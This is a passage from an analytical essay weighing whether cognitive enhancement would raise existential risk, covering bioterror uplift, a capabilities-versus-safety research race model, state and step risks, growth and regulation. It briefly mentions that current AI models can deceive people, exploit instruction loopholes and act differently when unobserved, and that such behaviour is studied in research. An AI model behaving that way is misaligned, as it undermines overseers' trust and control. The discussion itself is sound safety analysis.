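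But defenders would have to improve enormously. If 1.2 million people were capable of causing a catastrophe and were as willing as before, there would be slightly more than one attempt a year. To keep the yearly risk at 1 percent, defenders would have to stop more than 99 percent of attempts. They might manage that against a familiar disease. For a new one, they would have to identify the threat, develop a countermeasure and distribute it while people were dying. Persson and Savulescu gave the example of an experimental Ebola vaccine that worked in monkeys only when given within 30 minutes of exposure.

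Research can also be dangerous when the researchers mean no harm. Persson and Savulescu mentioned scientists who modified mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and made it lethal to every mouse they infected. Cleverer researchers might produce more knowledge of this kind by accident, and people with worse motives could then use it.

Harris had two further objections. One was that while enhancement is delayed, people die every day of diseases that enhanced scientists might have cured. This is a strong reason to want enhancement but has little bearing on existential risk, since humanity survives those deaths. The other was that incompetence may be as dangerous as malice. Harris cited the astronomer Martin Rees's warning about "global village idiots" and suggested that enhancement would leave fewer of them. Persson and Savulescu accepted that incompetence is dangerous but replied that they had never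 claimed moral enhancement would be enough.

Harris also hoped that cognitive enhancement would make people morally better. Prejudice often rests on false beliefs, which clear thinking can correct. Carter and Gordon went further in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), arguing that nobody can aim at one kind of enhancement without partly aiming at the other. Persson and Savulescu think the difficulty is that people often know what is right and do something else.

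The evidence on myside bias gives Harris little support here. Greater intelligence doesn't seem to weaken people's convictions much, and a terrorist's hatred is more like a conviction than a simple mistake.

### From lone attackers to whole societies

In their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*, Persson and Savulescu put more weight on dangers that nobody intends. They argue that human morality evolved in groups of no more than about 150 people. We care about family and friends, distrust strangers, discount the distant future, and feel less responsible when many others share the blame. *Moral Enhancement* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012), an article drawn from the book, applies this to climate change. Each polluter adds an imperceptible amount of carbon dioxide, and few want to make sacrifices while others don't.

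They doubt that democracy will solve the problem. According to the jury theorem, a large group of voters will almost certainly choose correctly if each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. If 10,000 voters each have a 51 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if a shared bias towards the present lowers each voter's chance to 49 percent, the majority will be wrong about 98 percent of the time.

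This version broadens the case for moral enhancement but has less to do with intelligence. Selfish voters can keep burning coal without new scientific discoveries, and cleverer engineers might reduce the sacrifice needed to stop.

The book also proposes surveillance as a more immediate defence against terrorists. The blogger Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Book review*, says it argues that people should be ready to give up their privacy so that the authorities can find anyone preparing a weapon of mass destruction. In the calculation, surveillance would reduce the share of attempts that succeed, though it would not make anyone kinder. Sotala thought the book dismissed the right to privacy far too quickly, in four pages, and ignored the danger that people who had harmed nobody would be punished for unusual desires or opinions. Sotala also complained that it spends only one chapter on moral enhancement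 and proposes few methods.

Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, acknowledged that no biomedical treatment existed for many of the tendencies that worried them. They described biological methods as one tool among several, and "maybe not the most important" compared with social and cultural change, but still wanted research into them. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, found the debate extremely polarised, with no consensus on any relevant aspect.

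It would be hard, however, to stop mass murderers without compulsory treatment. Suppose 90 percent of people volunteer for a drug that completely removes the wish to kill. The number of attempts falls by 90 percent if the volunteers are a random sample, but not at all if the people planning attacks are the ones who refuse.

### Is ability or intent the tighter limit?

Enhancement is most dangerous if many people already want to cause a catastrophe and lack only the ability. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, thinks this has usually been the case, because anyone can want to kill on a large scale but planning and carrying out an attack takes specialised knowledge. On this view, lack of capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motivation has. The record since the attacks of 11 September 2001 is consistent with this. According to the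 September article in CTC Sentinel, terrorists experimented with weapons of mass destruction in those years but produced only crude ones that killed few people.

The same record is consistent with lack of intent also limiting attacks. Many biologists have more relevant skill than any of those terrorists had, and they haven't attacked anyone. Lack of intent is the main limit on skilled people, while would-be killers mainly lack the ability. The danger comes from people with both ability and intent, and a pill for everyone would increase their number by making some would-be killers more able.

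How much it would enlarge the overlap depends on what else an attacker needs. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports that experts, when asked why biological attacks are so rare, disagreed about how hard one stage of the laboratory work is and whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night. An extra 30 IQ points would help much more with the laboratory work than with avoiding notice. My earlier figure of 1.2 million capable people is almost certainly too high, because it ignored equipment, training and secrecy.

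### AI tools and dangerous knowledge

Artificial intelligence can give people some of the benefits of expertise without changing their brains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with access to large language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also did better than experts with only the internet on three of the four sets for which expert results were available. The models often did better still on their own, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them.

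Practical skills are harder to pass on. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices in a real biology laboratory. Of the participants with AI, 5.2 percent completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

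Specialists disagree about how much this adds to the danger. An article in the May 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel found that AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient, but saw limited evidence that it changes the nature of terrorism. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) argues that AI is more likely to help with simpler attacks than with engineered plagues. Simpler attacks can be terrible without threatening humanity's survival. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* notes that AI models have improved markedly on biological tests, but that the effect on the actual risk is still unclear.

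AI is nevertheless spreading knowledge faster than enhancement could. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the biosecurity researcher Jasper Götting argues that getting a complete answer from a chatbot is very different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing. He is replying to sceptics who once said that chatbots told people nothing they couldn't find with a search engine. Anyone with an internet connection can have that help today, whereas a child born after genetic selection would need about two decades to become a scientist. Developers can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but refusals are harder to enforce once anyone can download and modify a model.

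Persson and Savulescu's argument is therefore weaker as a case against enhancement than it was in 2008. If AI soon gives most would-be attackers the knowledge they lack, enhancing people later will add few new attackers but could still add many defenders. If lack of practical skill still holds attackers back, the main worry is enhanced people who spend years in a laboratory, where colleagues and employers would have a chance to notice what they were doing.

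## Would enhancement speed up dangerous AI more than AI safety?

People who mean no harm can also cause a catastrophe. In a 2009 Less Wrong discussion of enhancement, one participant argued that many of the most pressing existential risks, such as accidents with AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, come from people who are fairly intelligent, fairly rational and well-intentioned. If so, a pill that produced more such people would increase the danger.

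Another participant replied that greater ability also helps the people who prevent disasters, so the objection doesn't show which effect is larger. Someone else pointed out that the two groups might not grow by the same factor, because it may take more intelligence to reduce a risk than to create one. Suppose helping to build a dangerous technology takes an IQ of 130, but helping to make it safe takes 145. Today, about 17 people could help build it for every one who could help make it safe. After the imaginary 30-point pill, the ratio would be about three to one.

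That is encouraging, but it is only about what people are able to do. Most people who could work on AI safety do something else, and extra intelligence may not help safety research and other AI research equally.

### Differential progress and a simple race

Bostrom proposed a rule for such cases in 2002 and applied it to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument* reconstructs the rule, people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from nature or other technologies. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon recommended in 2012 that research on AI safety should outpace research on AI capabilities. By this standard, enhancement has to speed up safety research more than it speeds up capabilities research.

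Whether enhancement lets safety arrive before AGI depends on how much it speeds up research on each, and on which is ahead now. Suppose, for illustration, that at today's pace AGI is 20 years away and a way to make it safe is 30 years away. Enhancement multiplies the speed of capabilities research by *a* and the speed of safety research by *b*. AGI then arrives after 20/*a* years and safety after 30/*b* years, so safety comes first only if *b*/*a* is greater than 1.5.

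| *a* | *b* | AGI arrives after | Safety arrives after | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 years | 30 years | AGI |
| 2 | 2 | 10 years | 15 years | AGI |
| 2 | 3 | 10 years | 10 years | Neither |
| 2 | 4 | 10 years | 7.5 years | Safety |
| 1.2 | 2 | 16.7 years | 15 years | Safety |

Doubling the speed of work on both dangerous AI and AI safety doesn't help, because dangerous AI still arrives first, and it arrives ten years sooner. If safety had been ahead at the start, doubling both speeds would have left it ahead. The same is true if nobody knows which is ahead, because doubling both speeds never changes which finishes first.

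Delay makes the requirement stricter. If enhancement takes 10 years to start working, capabilities research has 10 years left to run and safety research has 20, so *b*/*a* must exceed 2. With a 15-year delay, it must exceed 3.

The model leaves out the computers that research also needs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. It covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this period would last 18 months if nobody slows down.

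In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples every year. If four times the computing power doubles the speed of research, as in one of Gan's examples, then doubling researchers' productivity would shorten the 18 months to about 11 rather than nine, because the company would finish before the months when it would have had the most computers. In the model, the speed of safety research depends on its share of computing power, not the amount, so finishing earlier doesn't reduce the gain. With every computer devoted to safety, learning enough to keep the most advanced AI under the scenario's limit on risk would take 17.2 months. Doubling productivity would halve that to 8.6.

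An equal boost to both kinds of researcher favours safety on these assumptions, but the result depends heavily on them. Gan bases the scenario on the AI Futures Project's judgements and stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Once AI has automated software engineering, AI systems would be doing much of the research, so human researchers' intelligence would matter less.

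### Why Bostrom favoured enhancement anyway

Arriving sooner has no advantages in the simple race, but Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks shows when it might have some. A state risk comes from being in a situation and grows with the time spent there. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

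The creation of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, is the standard example of a step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes it as a spike in risk. After the spike, total risk would probably stop rising, either because the catastrophe had happened or because the AI could prevent all later ones. Delaying superintelligence therefore leaves people exposed for longer to other risks, including those from other new technologies.

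Whether that matters depends on how large the other risks are. Suppose they add up to 0.1 percent a year. The chance of catastrophe is then about 2 percent over 20 years and 1 percent over 10, so bringing a safe superintelligence forward by a decade lowers it by about one percentage point. If haste raises the risk from the AI itself by even that much, the benefit disappears. If the other risks were 1 percent a year, the reduction would be nearly 9 points, and haste would be easier to defend.

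Bostrom thought the state risks were low compared with the step risk from AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a later session of the online reading group on his book, this is a large part of why he considered faster progress in computer hardware undesirable. Better hardware brings machine intelligence sooner and lets people build it by brute force, with less understanding of how it works.

A blog summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), quotes Bostrom as expecting cognitive enhancement to speed up progress on machine intelligence, the control problem (how to keep a superintelligence from doing harm) and much else. He still favoured enhancement because he thought it would leave people better prepared to solve the control problem. Enhancement should increase understanding, whereas hardware can replace it. Understanding matters more when people can't learn by trial and error,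 and nobody can safely practise on a superintelligence. In terms of the race, Bostrom was betting that *b* would be larger than *a*.

The reading group also discussed an objection from Kenzi Amodei to the claim that state risks are low. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of other civilisations. Some obstacle must therefore make it extremely rare for a star to produce a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. If the obstacle still lies ahead of us, we should expect to fail at it too. A runaway AI is a poor candidate, because it would probably spread through space just as visibly. The danger would more likely be something else, perhaps something nobody has thought of, and we would have more reason to hurry past it.

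One participant replied that an AI could destroy its makers without colonising anything. Another thought that the known dangers, even combined, were not nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which suggests that the obstacle is already behind us. The absence of aliens is a shaky reason to hurry AI, but a large danger unrelated to AI would justify hurrying.

The distinction also applies to a suggestion from the 2009 discussion that risk would fall drastically if nobody had an IQ above 100. The risk in any one year might fall, but a population that never learned to deflect an asteroid or stop a plague would stay exposed to both, and over a long enough time its chance of extinction would approach 100 percent.

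Gan treats AI as both kinds of risk. Training a stronger model is a step with an unknown outcome, and a model already in use can act against its developers' intentions in any month. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which adds to the second risk, so it helps only if safety researchers use the extra time well.

### Would a slower economy help?

Enhancement might also affect AI indirectly by making the world richer. Muehlhauser gave no argument in his essay that slower growth was safer, but his colleague at MIRI had given one a few months earlier.

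Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013; "FAI" is Friendly AI) that if it weren't for AI, he would still consider economic growth one of the greatest goods, as he did growing up. He thought Friendly AI needs a long chain of insights, each depending on the ones before. In his view, unfriendly AI can be pieced together from many parts, so many groups can work on it at once, and it gains more from computing power. A richer world has more groups and more computers. Yudkowsky said he would prefer unfriendly AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035.

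The effect could be large. In the illustrative race, suppose growth doubles the number of researchers in both fields. If capabilities research can be divided perfectly among them, AGI arrives in 10 years instead of 20. If half of the safety work must be done in sequence, that half still takes 15 years and the other half takes 7.5, so safety arrives in 22.5 years instead of 30. Safety then arrives 12.5 years after AGI, up from 10.

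Katja Grace, in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but thought he had the effect of growth backwards. If the population stays about the same, growth means each person gets more done. A researcher whose car drives itself, for example, has more time for research. One person can then finish work that would otherwise have passed through several people, each of whom would have started out knowing nothing about it. This helps research that is hard to divide.

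Grace's point applies even more strongly to enhancement than to growth. Hiring more people can't do much to speed up a chain of insights, but people who think better may get through it faster. Yudkowsky's argument therefore counts against enhancement only to the extent that enhancement works by making the world richer and drawing more people and machines into AI.

People who replied to Yudkowsky made other points. One thought his argument needed so many premises that the chance of all of them being true was below 1 percent. Yudkowsky answered that anyone could make a moon landing look impossible by listing steps that supposedly all had to succeed, when some would turn out to be unnecessary and others would have alternatives. Another person worried that a stagnant society would become bitter and cutthroat, and so a bad place to develop AGI. A third imagined that genetic engineering would soon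 produce a generation of extremely clever people who would take over AI research as adults. Faster economic growth would then make it more likely that ordinary people built AGI before that generation grew up.

Perhaps the strongest comment was that research is such a small part of the economy that almost anything could affect it more than overall growth does. Later events support this. Gan cites an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. An economy growing at 3 percent a year takes 23 years to double. The pace of AI progress has depended far more on how much investors chose to spend on it than on world economic growth.

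Economists have since studied the question for technology in general and tend to disagree with Yudkowsky. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that speeding up all technology equally may raise the risk of a man-made existential catastrophe in the short run. But it usually lowers the chance that one ever happens, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Richer societies are also willing to give up more for safety, so risk may first rise with development and then fall. In a new version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

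They allow for exceptions, including extreme failures of policy, and someone who expects AI companies to race ahead of any regulation could argue that AI is such an exception. The model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives a reason for more caution. In this model, the harm from a technology can be harder to remedy once people use it on a large scale, so expanding its use slowly leaves more time for remedies such as safety research.

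Enhancement would speed up technology most where progress depends on difficult ideas and least where it depends on money, machines or permission. Its direct effect on dangerous AI research and AI safety research therefore seems more important than its effect on growth.

### Which research would make better use of the extra brainpower?

Benson-Tilsen thinks that amplification would probably reduce the risk from AGI, but tried to make the best case for the opposite view in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. It lists many reasons why amplification might speed up dangerous work more than protective work. Benson-Tilsen does not believe many of them as stated, but says that some give "real pause".

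The list divides capabilities research into "Red" research, which scales up ideas that already work using large training runs and a lot of money, and "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Enhancement would speed up Blue research more, because Blue research is held back by a lack of difficult ideas. It is also harder to regulate, since people can do much of it on ordinary computers, and in Benson-Tilsen's view it brings AGI closer in the long run. If AGI arrives soon, it will probably come from Red research, which needs chips and electricity as well as talent. In that case *a* would be lower than we would expect from the need for brilliant ideas alone.

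Much of the list compares capabilities research with alignment research. Capabilities researchers can try many things at once, and one good idea leads to others. For example, they can combine a new training method with many existing designs and datasets. In alignment, a new idea is often a reason why some kind of solution can't work, and a newcomer has to learn all of these reasons before doing anything useful.

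Benson-Tilsen compares this with an open question in computer science, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Researchers have proved that whole classes of strategies for answering it must fail, and anyone who tries to answer it without knowing this will probably waste time on one of them.

This describes the alignment research of the 2010s better than that of 2026. Much of the work is now experimental. Some researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and see whether others can find it. Some look inside models for the causes of particular behaviour, and others test whether models behave differently when they seem to be unobserved. Separate teams can do this at the same time and use one another's tools. There is little reason to think extra people or intelligence would help this experimental work less than they would help capabilities research. The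 comparison still holds for theoretical work, such as asking what it would mean for a system much cleverer than people to want what people want.

Feedback for safety researchers has improved for the same reason. Capabilities researchers always have something to work on, because they can see what current systems do badly and soon test whether a change has helped. Benson-Tilsen argues that most of the important problems in alignment will appear only in a real AGI, so experiments on anything weaker reveal little. But today's models are capable enough to deceive people and exploit loopholes in their instructions, and safety researchers can study that directly. Gan reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, considers safety research far more productive with today's models than it was a few years ago.

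But fast feedback isn't always useful. A higher score is a success for a capabilities researcher who wants one, but it may show a safety researcher only that the model is more capable. A safety method may also work on a model that people can check and fail on one that they can't. Gan finds that the results depend heavily on how much of the safety knowledge gained from one generation of models still protects people from the next. Enhanced researchers might run more experiments without getting closer to an answer if they run the wrong ones.

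Another reason on the list is that alignment depends more on traits that IQ tests don't measure well. Benson-Tilsen mentions patience, the humility to look for flaws in one's own ideas, a habit of thinking like an attacker, and the discipline to abandon a fascinating problem that doesn't matter. The evidence on myside bias partly supports this claim.

Experiments make up for some of these weaknesses. If researchers are too fond of their own method, a rival team can prove them wrong, so the field depends less on any one person's humility. But somebody still has to choose what to test and decide when the results are good enough to go ahead, and nothing corrects a mistake that everyone shares.

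Benson-Tilsen also suggests that capabilities research can use many fairly clever people, whereas alignment gains most from a few extremely clever ones. If that is right, enhancement should help alignment more, because shifting a bell curve upwards increases the numbers proportionally more at the very top. Even a five-point rise in average IQ would roughly double the number of people above 130 and nearly quadruple the number above 160. The argument would count against enhancement only if the method raised people to a moderately high level and no further.

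### Where would the enhanced people work?

Money, status and ambitious technical puzzles now attract talented people to capabilities research. Benson-Tilsen points out that people keep joining the field even though warnings about AGI are everywhere, and fears that children with enhanced intelligence would grow up hearing the same warnings and join anyway.

A commenter similarly argued that millions of people have IQs above 145, but hardly any of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI, and gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example of someone who isn't. Benson-Tilsen was still thinking about this objection, but expected to conclude that amplification remained valuable and that good parenting and a healthy intellectual community would also be important for enhanced children.

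The imbalance doesn't show that *a* would exceed *b*. The race model already includes it, as one reason why safety starts out 10 years behind. Whether *a* exceeds *b* depends on how much each field would grow in proportion to its present size, and a small field can grow quickly. Suppose 100,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and 1,000 enhanced people join them. If 900 choose capabilities and 100 choose safety, capabilities research grows by 0.9 percent and safety research by 10 percent. Capabilities research would grow by the larger proportion only if fewer than one in a hundred of the enhanced recruits chose safety.

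Pay is also less of an obstacle than it was. When Muehlhauser wrote, a few small non-profits did most safety research. The leading AI companies now have safety teams, so a young researcher can work on safety without giving up a career in the industry. But a company that pays for safety research can decide which questions its researchers study.

Some items on the list concern the character of the people who would use the technology. Those willing to try a controversial method on themselves or their children may also be more willing than average to ignore warnings about AI. Some enhanced people might become reckless or stop caring about society if others persecuted them. Exceptionally clever people might trust their own judgement too much, and if they formed a close community, they might all make the same mistake. These are guesses, and they apply mainly to the first users, because a method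 that had become as ordinary as IVF would also attract less rebellious people.

Enhancement could speed up capabilities research before any enhanced person started work. AI companies might hurry because they feared that a smarter generation would replace or restrain them, and governments might hurry if a rival country were enhancing its people. But the companies are already racing one another, so the extra pressure would probably be small.

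### Would regulators keep up?

People could also reduce the danger by limiting AI research until it is safe. Benson-Tilsen doubts that extra intelligence would speed this up much, because explaining the danger to the public takes patient work more than new ideas. Politicians also need time to understand the danger, negotiate and deal with lobbyists, and they have other things to worry about. If the enhancement were genetic, hardly anyone now alive would have it, so most voters and officials would think no faster than before.

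Even an equal boost to capabilities and safety research could do harm if regulation doesn't speed up too. Suppose effective regulation takes 15 years regardless of enhancement. At today's pace in the illustrative race, AGI takes 20 years, so regulation arrives in time to hold it back until safety research is finished. If enhancement doubles both research speeds, AGI arrives after 10 years, five years before the regulation. Benson-Tilsen adds that control may fail suddenly. Like tax evaders or film pirates, researchers who get far enough ahead of the authorities may be able to ignore them.

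How well this argument fits 2026 depends on the kind of rule. The AI Futures Project has suggested limiting the existential risk that each company may cause to, for example, 1 percent a month. That limit is generous, since a company that stayed just under it for a year would have about an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. To enforce it, outside assessors would have to measure the risk from a particular model, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Regulation of this kind therefore needs new ideas, and cleverer people might well find them sooner.

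Another of the group's proposals needs far fewer. It would require a company to devote at least 70 percent of its computing power to customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities. Officials would have to check how the computers were used, but they wouldn't have to measure the risk. In Gan's scenario, an unregulated company gives 50 percent to capabilities and 5 percent to safety. The rule would cut the capabilities share to 5 percent or less and raise the safety share to at least 25 percent, which lowers *a* and raises *b* without making anyone cleverer.

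## Why do others expect enhancement to lower the risk?

Supporters of enhancement expect cleverer people to be better at devising such rules, defending them against lobbyists and persuading rival governments to adopt them. Benson-Tilsen, who also listed the dangers of amplification, gives the fullest list of reasons for optimism in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. Most are versions of the intuition that people mostly want good things and that intelligence helps them get what they want. Benson-Tilsen admits exceptions, including people who sell leaded petrol or do AI capabilities research.

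The optimistic case is older than Muehlhauser's essay. In 2009 the Less Wrong user Roko proposed raising intelligence to reduce existential risk. Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's co-author on *Cognitive Enhancement*, didn't know whether it would work, but he noted that intelligence correlates with cooperation and long-term thinking, and thought that more intelligence would probably help people discover and reduce risks.

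Their evidence came mostly from comparisons between countries. Sandberg cited a 2008 study by the psychologist Heiner Rindermann, which found that education and cognitive ability had larger effects on democracy and the rule of law than national income did. Roko cited a finding that atheism is more common in countries with higher average test scores, along with Stanovich and West's list of biases that more able people avoid. One reader replied that such comparisons mostly separate rich, healthy countries from poor ones. Rich countries tend to have better schools and better governments, so test scores and good government would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

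Another participant argued from the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain ordered the crew to make the torpedo ready, and by some accounts a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of using it. The participant interpreted this as a clever man restraining a stupid one, but nobody compared their IQs, and the captain seems to have acted out of fury and exhaustion. A reader objected that the desire to think through consequences probably matters more than IQ at such moments. Muehlhauser raised much the same worry four years later.

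### The reversal test

The best-known argument for enhancement comes from Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006). They suspected that many objections to raising intelligence come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In one study they cite, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with a very reliable supply, 60 percent preferred to keep it, and 58 percent of those with a cheaper, less reliable supply preferred to keep theirs. Fewer than 6 percent of either group wanted the service the other group had.

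Bostrom and Ord test for this bias by asking people who think raising intelligence would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Most say no, which implies that today's level is better than any level close to it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, since most levels would have a better one nearby. Unless these people can explain the coincidence, we should suspect that they favour what they are used to.

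Bostrom and Ord asked whether enhancement would be good overall. Benson-Tilsen applies their test to existential risk, arguing that making people less smart would not lower the risk and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, so making people smarter would probably lower the risk. Benson-Tilsen jokingly calls this three-line argument a proof but says it isn't one.

It depends almost entirely on the first line, which many people who fear enhancement need not accept. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that an objector passes the test by welcoming the opposite change. Their example is the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement and seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like. Someone who thinks slower progress is safer can similarly say that a less intelligent population would be safer because it would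 take longer to build AGI.

Other objectors can explain why today's level of intelligence might be special. Benson-Tilsen offers one explanation in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, replying directly to the reversal test. People built their institutions, including those that control dangerous technology, around the abilities people have now, so a fast change in either direction would disrupt them. A 2009 commenter imagined everyone becoming perfectly truthful overnight. Courts have rules for dealing with witnesses who aren't fully truthful, so trials might go worse for a while. Lowering intelligence would have its own dangers, because less able people would be in charge of the existing nuclear weapons.

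Bostrom and Ord reply that the burdens of a transition, such as rewriting school curricula and tax codes, come once, while the benefits are permanent. But a single period of upheaval could cause an existential catastrophe, which would also be permanent. Suppose that enhancement halves the risk of existential catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 percent a year, but that the upheaval of introducing it adds a one-time risk of 3 percent. The total chance of catastrophe is then higher with enhancement for the first 30 years and lower after that. If AGI arrives within those 30 years and settles humanity's fate, the benefit comes too late. This objection is weaker if the change is gradual, as it would be with genetic selection, because institutions would have decades to adjust.

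Bostrom and Ord designed a second version of the test to take such costs into account. They imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and everyone takes it. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will make people cleverer than they ever were. Nearly everyone would say that people should not poison the water to prevent this. But leaving the water alone has the same result as enhancing a population that was never poisoned, so we should approve of that enhancement too.

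The story is effective against a general dislike of enhancement. It is less informative about existential risk, because most reasons not to poison people have nothing to do with extinction. The gain in the story is also small, whereas Benson-Tilsen hopes for gains of two or three standard deviations. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak.

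Enhancement on that scale would have unpredictable effects, which some people see as a reason to avoid it. Bostrom and Ord answer by imagining a tribe of *Australopithecus*, a small-brained relative of early humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could never have foreseen literature, music or medicine, and would have missed all of them by deciding against the change. The argument is persuasive about the quality of life, but the example also suggests that enhancement raises existential risk, since human intelligence made possible most of the dangers we face today.

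### Narrow targets and a single attempt

Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that causing a disaster with AGI takes less understanding than succeeding with it. Similarly, it is much easier to pile up nuclear material until it melts down than to get usable power from it. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deep, and what to do afterwards to help the patient.

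A failed attempt to make AGI safe could kill everyone, so trial and error may not work. People trying to build AGI without worrying about safety have an easier task, because they survive each failure and can try again. Benson-Tilsen therefore concludes that a greater ability to find difficult ideas would do more for good outcomes than for bad ones.

Persson and Savulescu also start from the premise that harming is easier than helping, but they conclude that enhancement is dangerous. Who is right depends on what people can already do. Extra intelligence adds little danger if plenty of people are already clever enough to build a disastrous AI, and it may let them build a safe one. But if a disastrous AI is still slightly too hard to build, extra intelligence will make that possible first.

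Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI strategy for two decades, suggested that the risk of accidentally building unfriendly AI follows an inverted U as the builders' intelligence increases. The most dangerous people are in the middle, because people of low ability can't build anything dangerous, while people of extremely high ability could build something safe or would know not to try. If Dai's curve is right, a moderate rise in intelligence could increase the risk even though a very large one would reduce it.

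A further difficulty with narrow targets is that, as *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out, building a safe AGI probably takes most of the advances that an unsafe one takes, plus some more. In the illustrative race, AGI was 20 years away and safety 30, and both kinds of work went on at the same time. Suppose instead that the last ten years of safety work can't begin until researchers know how to build AGI. Doubling everyone's speed cuts those ten years to five, and a tenfold increase cuts them to one, but the safety work still finishes after AGI becomes possible. However clever the researchers are, everyone who could build AGI has to hold back until then. Enhancement would shorten the wait and perhaps make it easier to enforce.

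### Would abundance make AGI less tempting?

People want AGI largely for what it might give them, such as cures for diseases, cheap energy, longer lives and better entertainment. Benson-Tilsen argues that if millions of amplified people were already providing these things, fewer people would want to take the risk of pursuing AGI, and those who still did would find the risk harder to justify in public.

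History gives this little support. Investment in AI has grown as the world has become richer, and the leading companies are in some of the richest places on Earth. Much of their motive is to beat their rivals, and that would remain even if many diseases were cured. An amplified scientist also takes more than 20 years to raise and must be paid a salary, whereas a company can run as many copies of an AI as its computers allow.

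Benson-Tilsen also expects abundance to make society healthier in ways that reduce the risk. A richer society could afford to watch AI developers more closely, and its members might care more about the distant future. It could also treat very clever children better. Benson-Tilsen suspects that some of them turn to capabilities research because they were bored or bullied at school and had too few friends who could keep up with them. The share might be 4 percent or 40 percent, and Benson-Tilsen calls the idea speculative.

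The argument about power is stronger. Benson-Tilsen thinks most people don't want anyone to advance towards AGI, but a minority does it anyway. If only a few people could use amplification, it might help that minority escape control. If everyone could use it, the majority would also become more capable, and better able to restrain the minority. This assumes that the majority fails to restrain the minority because it lacks ability. If people fail to control AI companies because they are busy, divided or indifferent, greater intelligence will help them less.

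Amplification might also divide people further. According to *New cause area*, only about 30 percent of the public supports using reproductive genetics to increase intelligence. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that a political fight over amplification could distract governments from AI, and that people without it might lose faith in their own future. A critic who replied to *New cause area* imagined Bulgaria adopting the technology while Romania banned it, and predicted that Bulgarians would come to treat Romanians as inferiors.

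Benson-Tilsen replied that amplified children would vary so much that no clear line would separate them from others, and that the technology should be cheap and open to all. Whether such a line appeared would depend on the size of the gain. If two groups start out equal and one gains 30 IQ points, a random member of that group will outscore a random member of the other about 92 percent of the time, a difference people would notice.

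### Smarter than Einstein

*HIA and X-risk part 2* compares people who gain IQ but not wisdom to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. The result would be a disaster unless the child also had an adult's self-control, in which case it would do little harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think that if intelligence rose far enough, something like that self-control might come with it.

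*Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for enhancement on the grounds that when human researchers believe they have solved a problem as hard as alignment, their belief is only weakly related to whether they have. It doesn't claim that alignment is impossible. Alchemists sincerely thought they were close to making gold. Scientists cling to pet theories until the evidence overwhelms them, and some never give in. The world usually survives such mistakes, but it might not survive one about superintelligence.

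A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a team considers many designs for a superintelligence, and its checks approve 95 percent of the safe ones. The table shows how much to trust the team's approval.

| Share of designs that are safe | Share of unsafe designs that pass the checks | Chance that an approved design is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 35% |
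| 1 in 2 | 20% | 83% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 91% |
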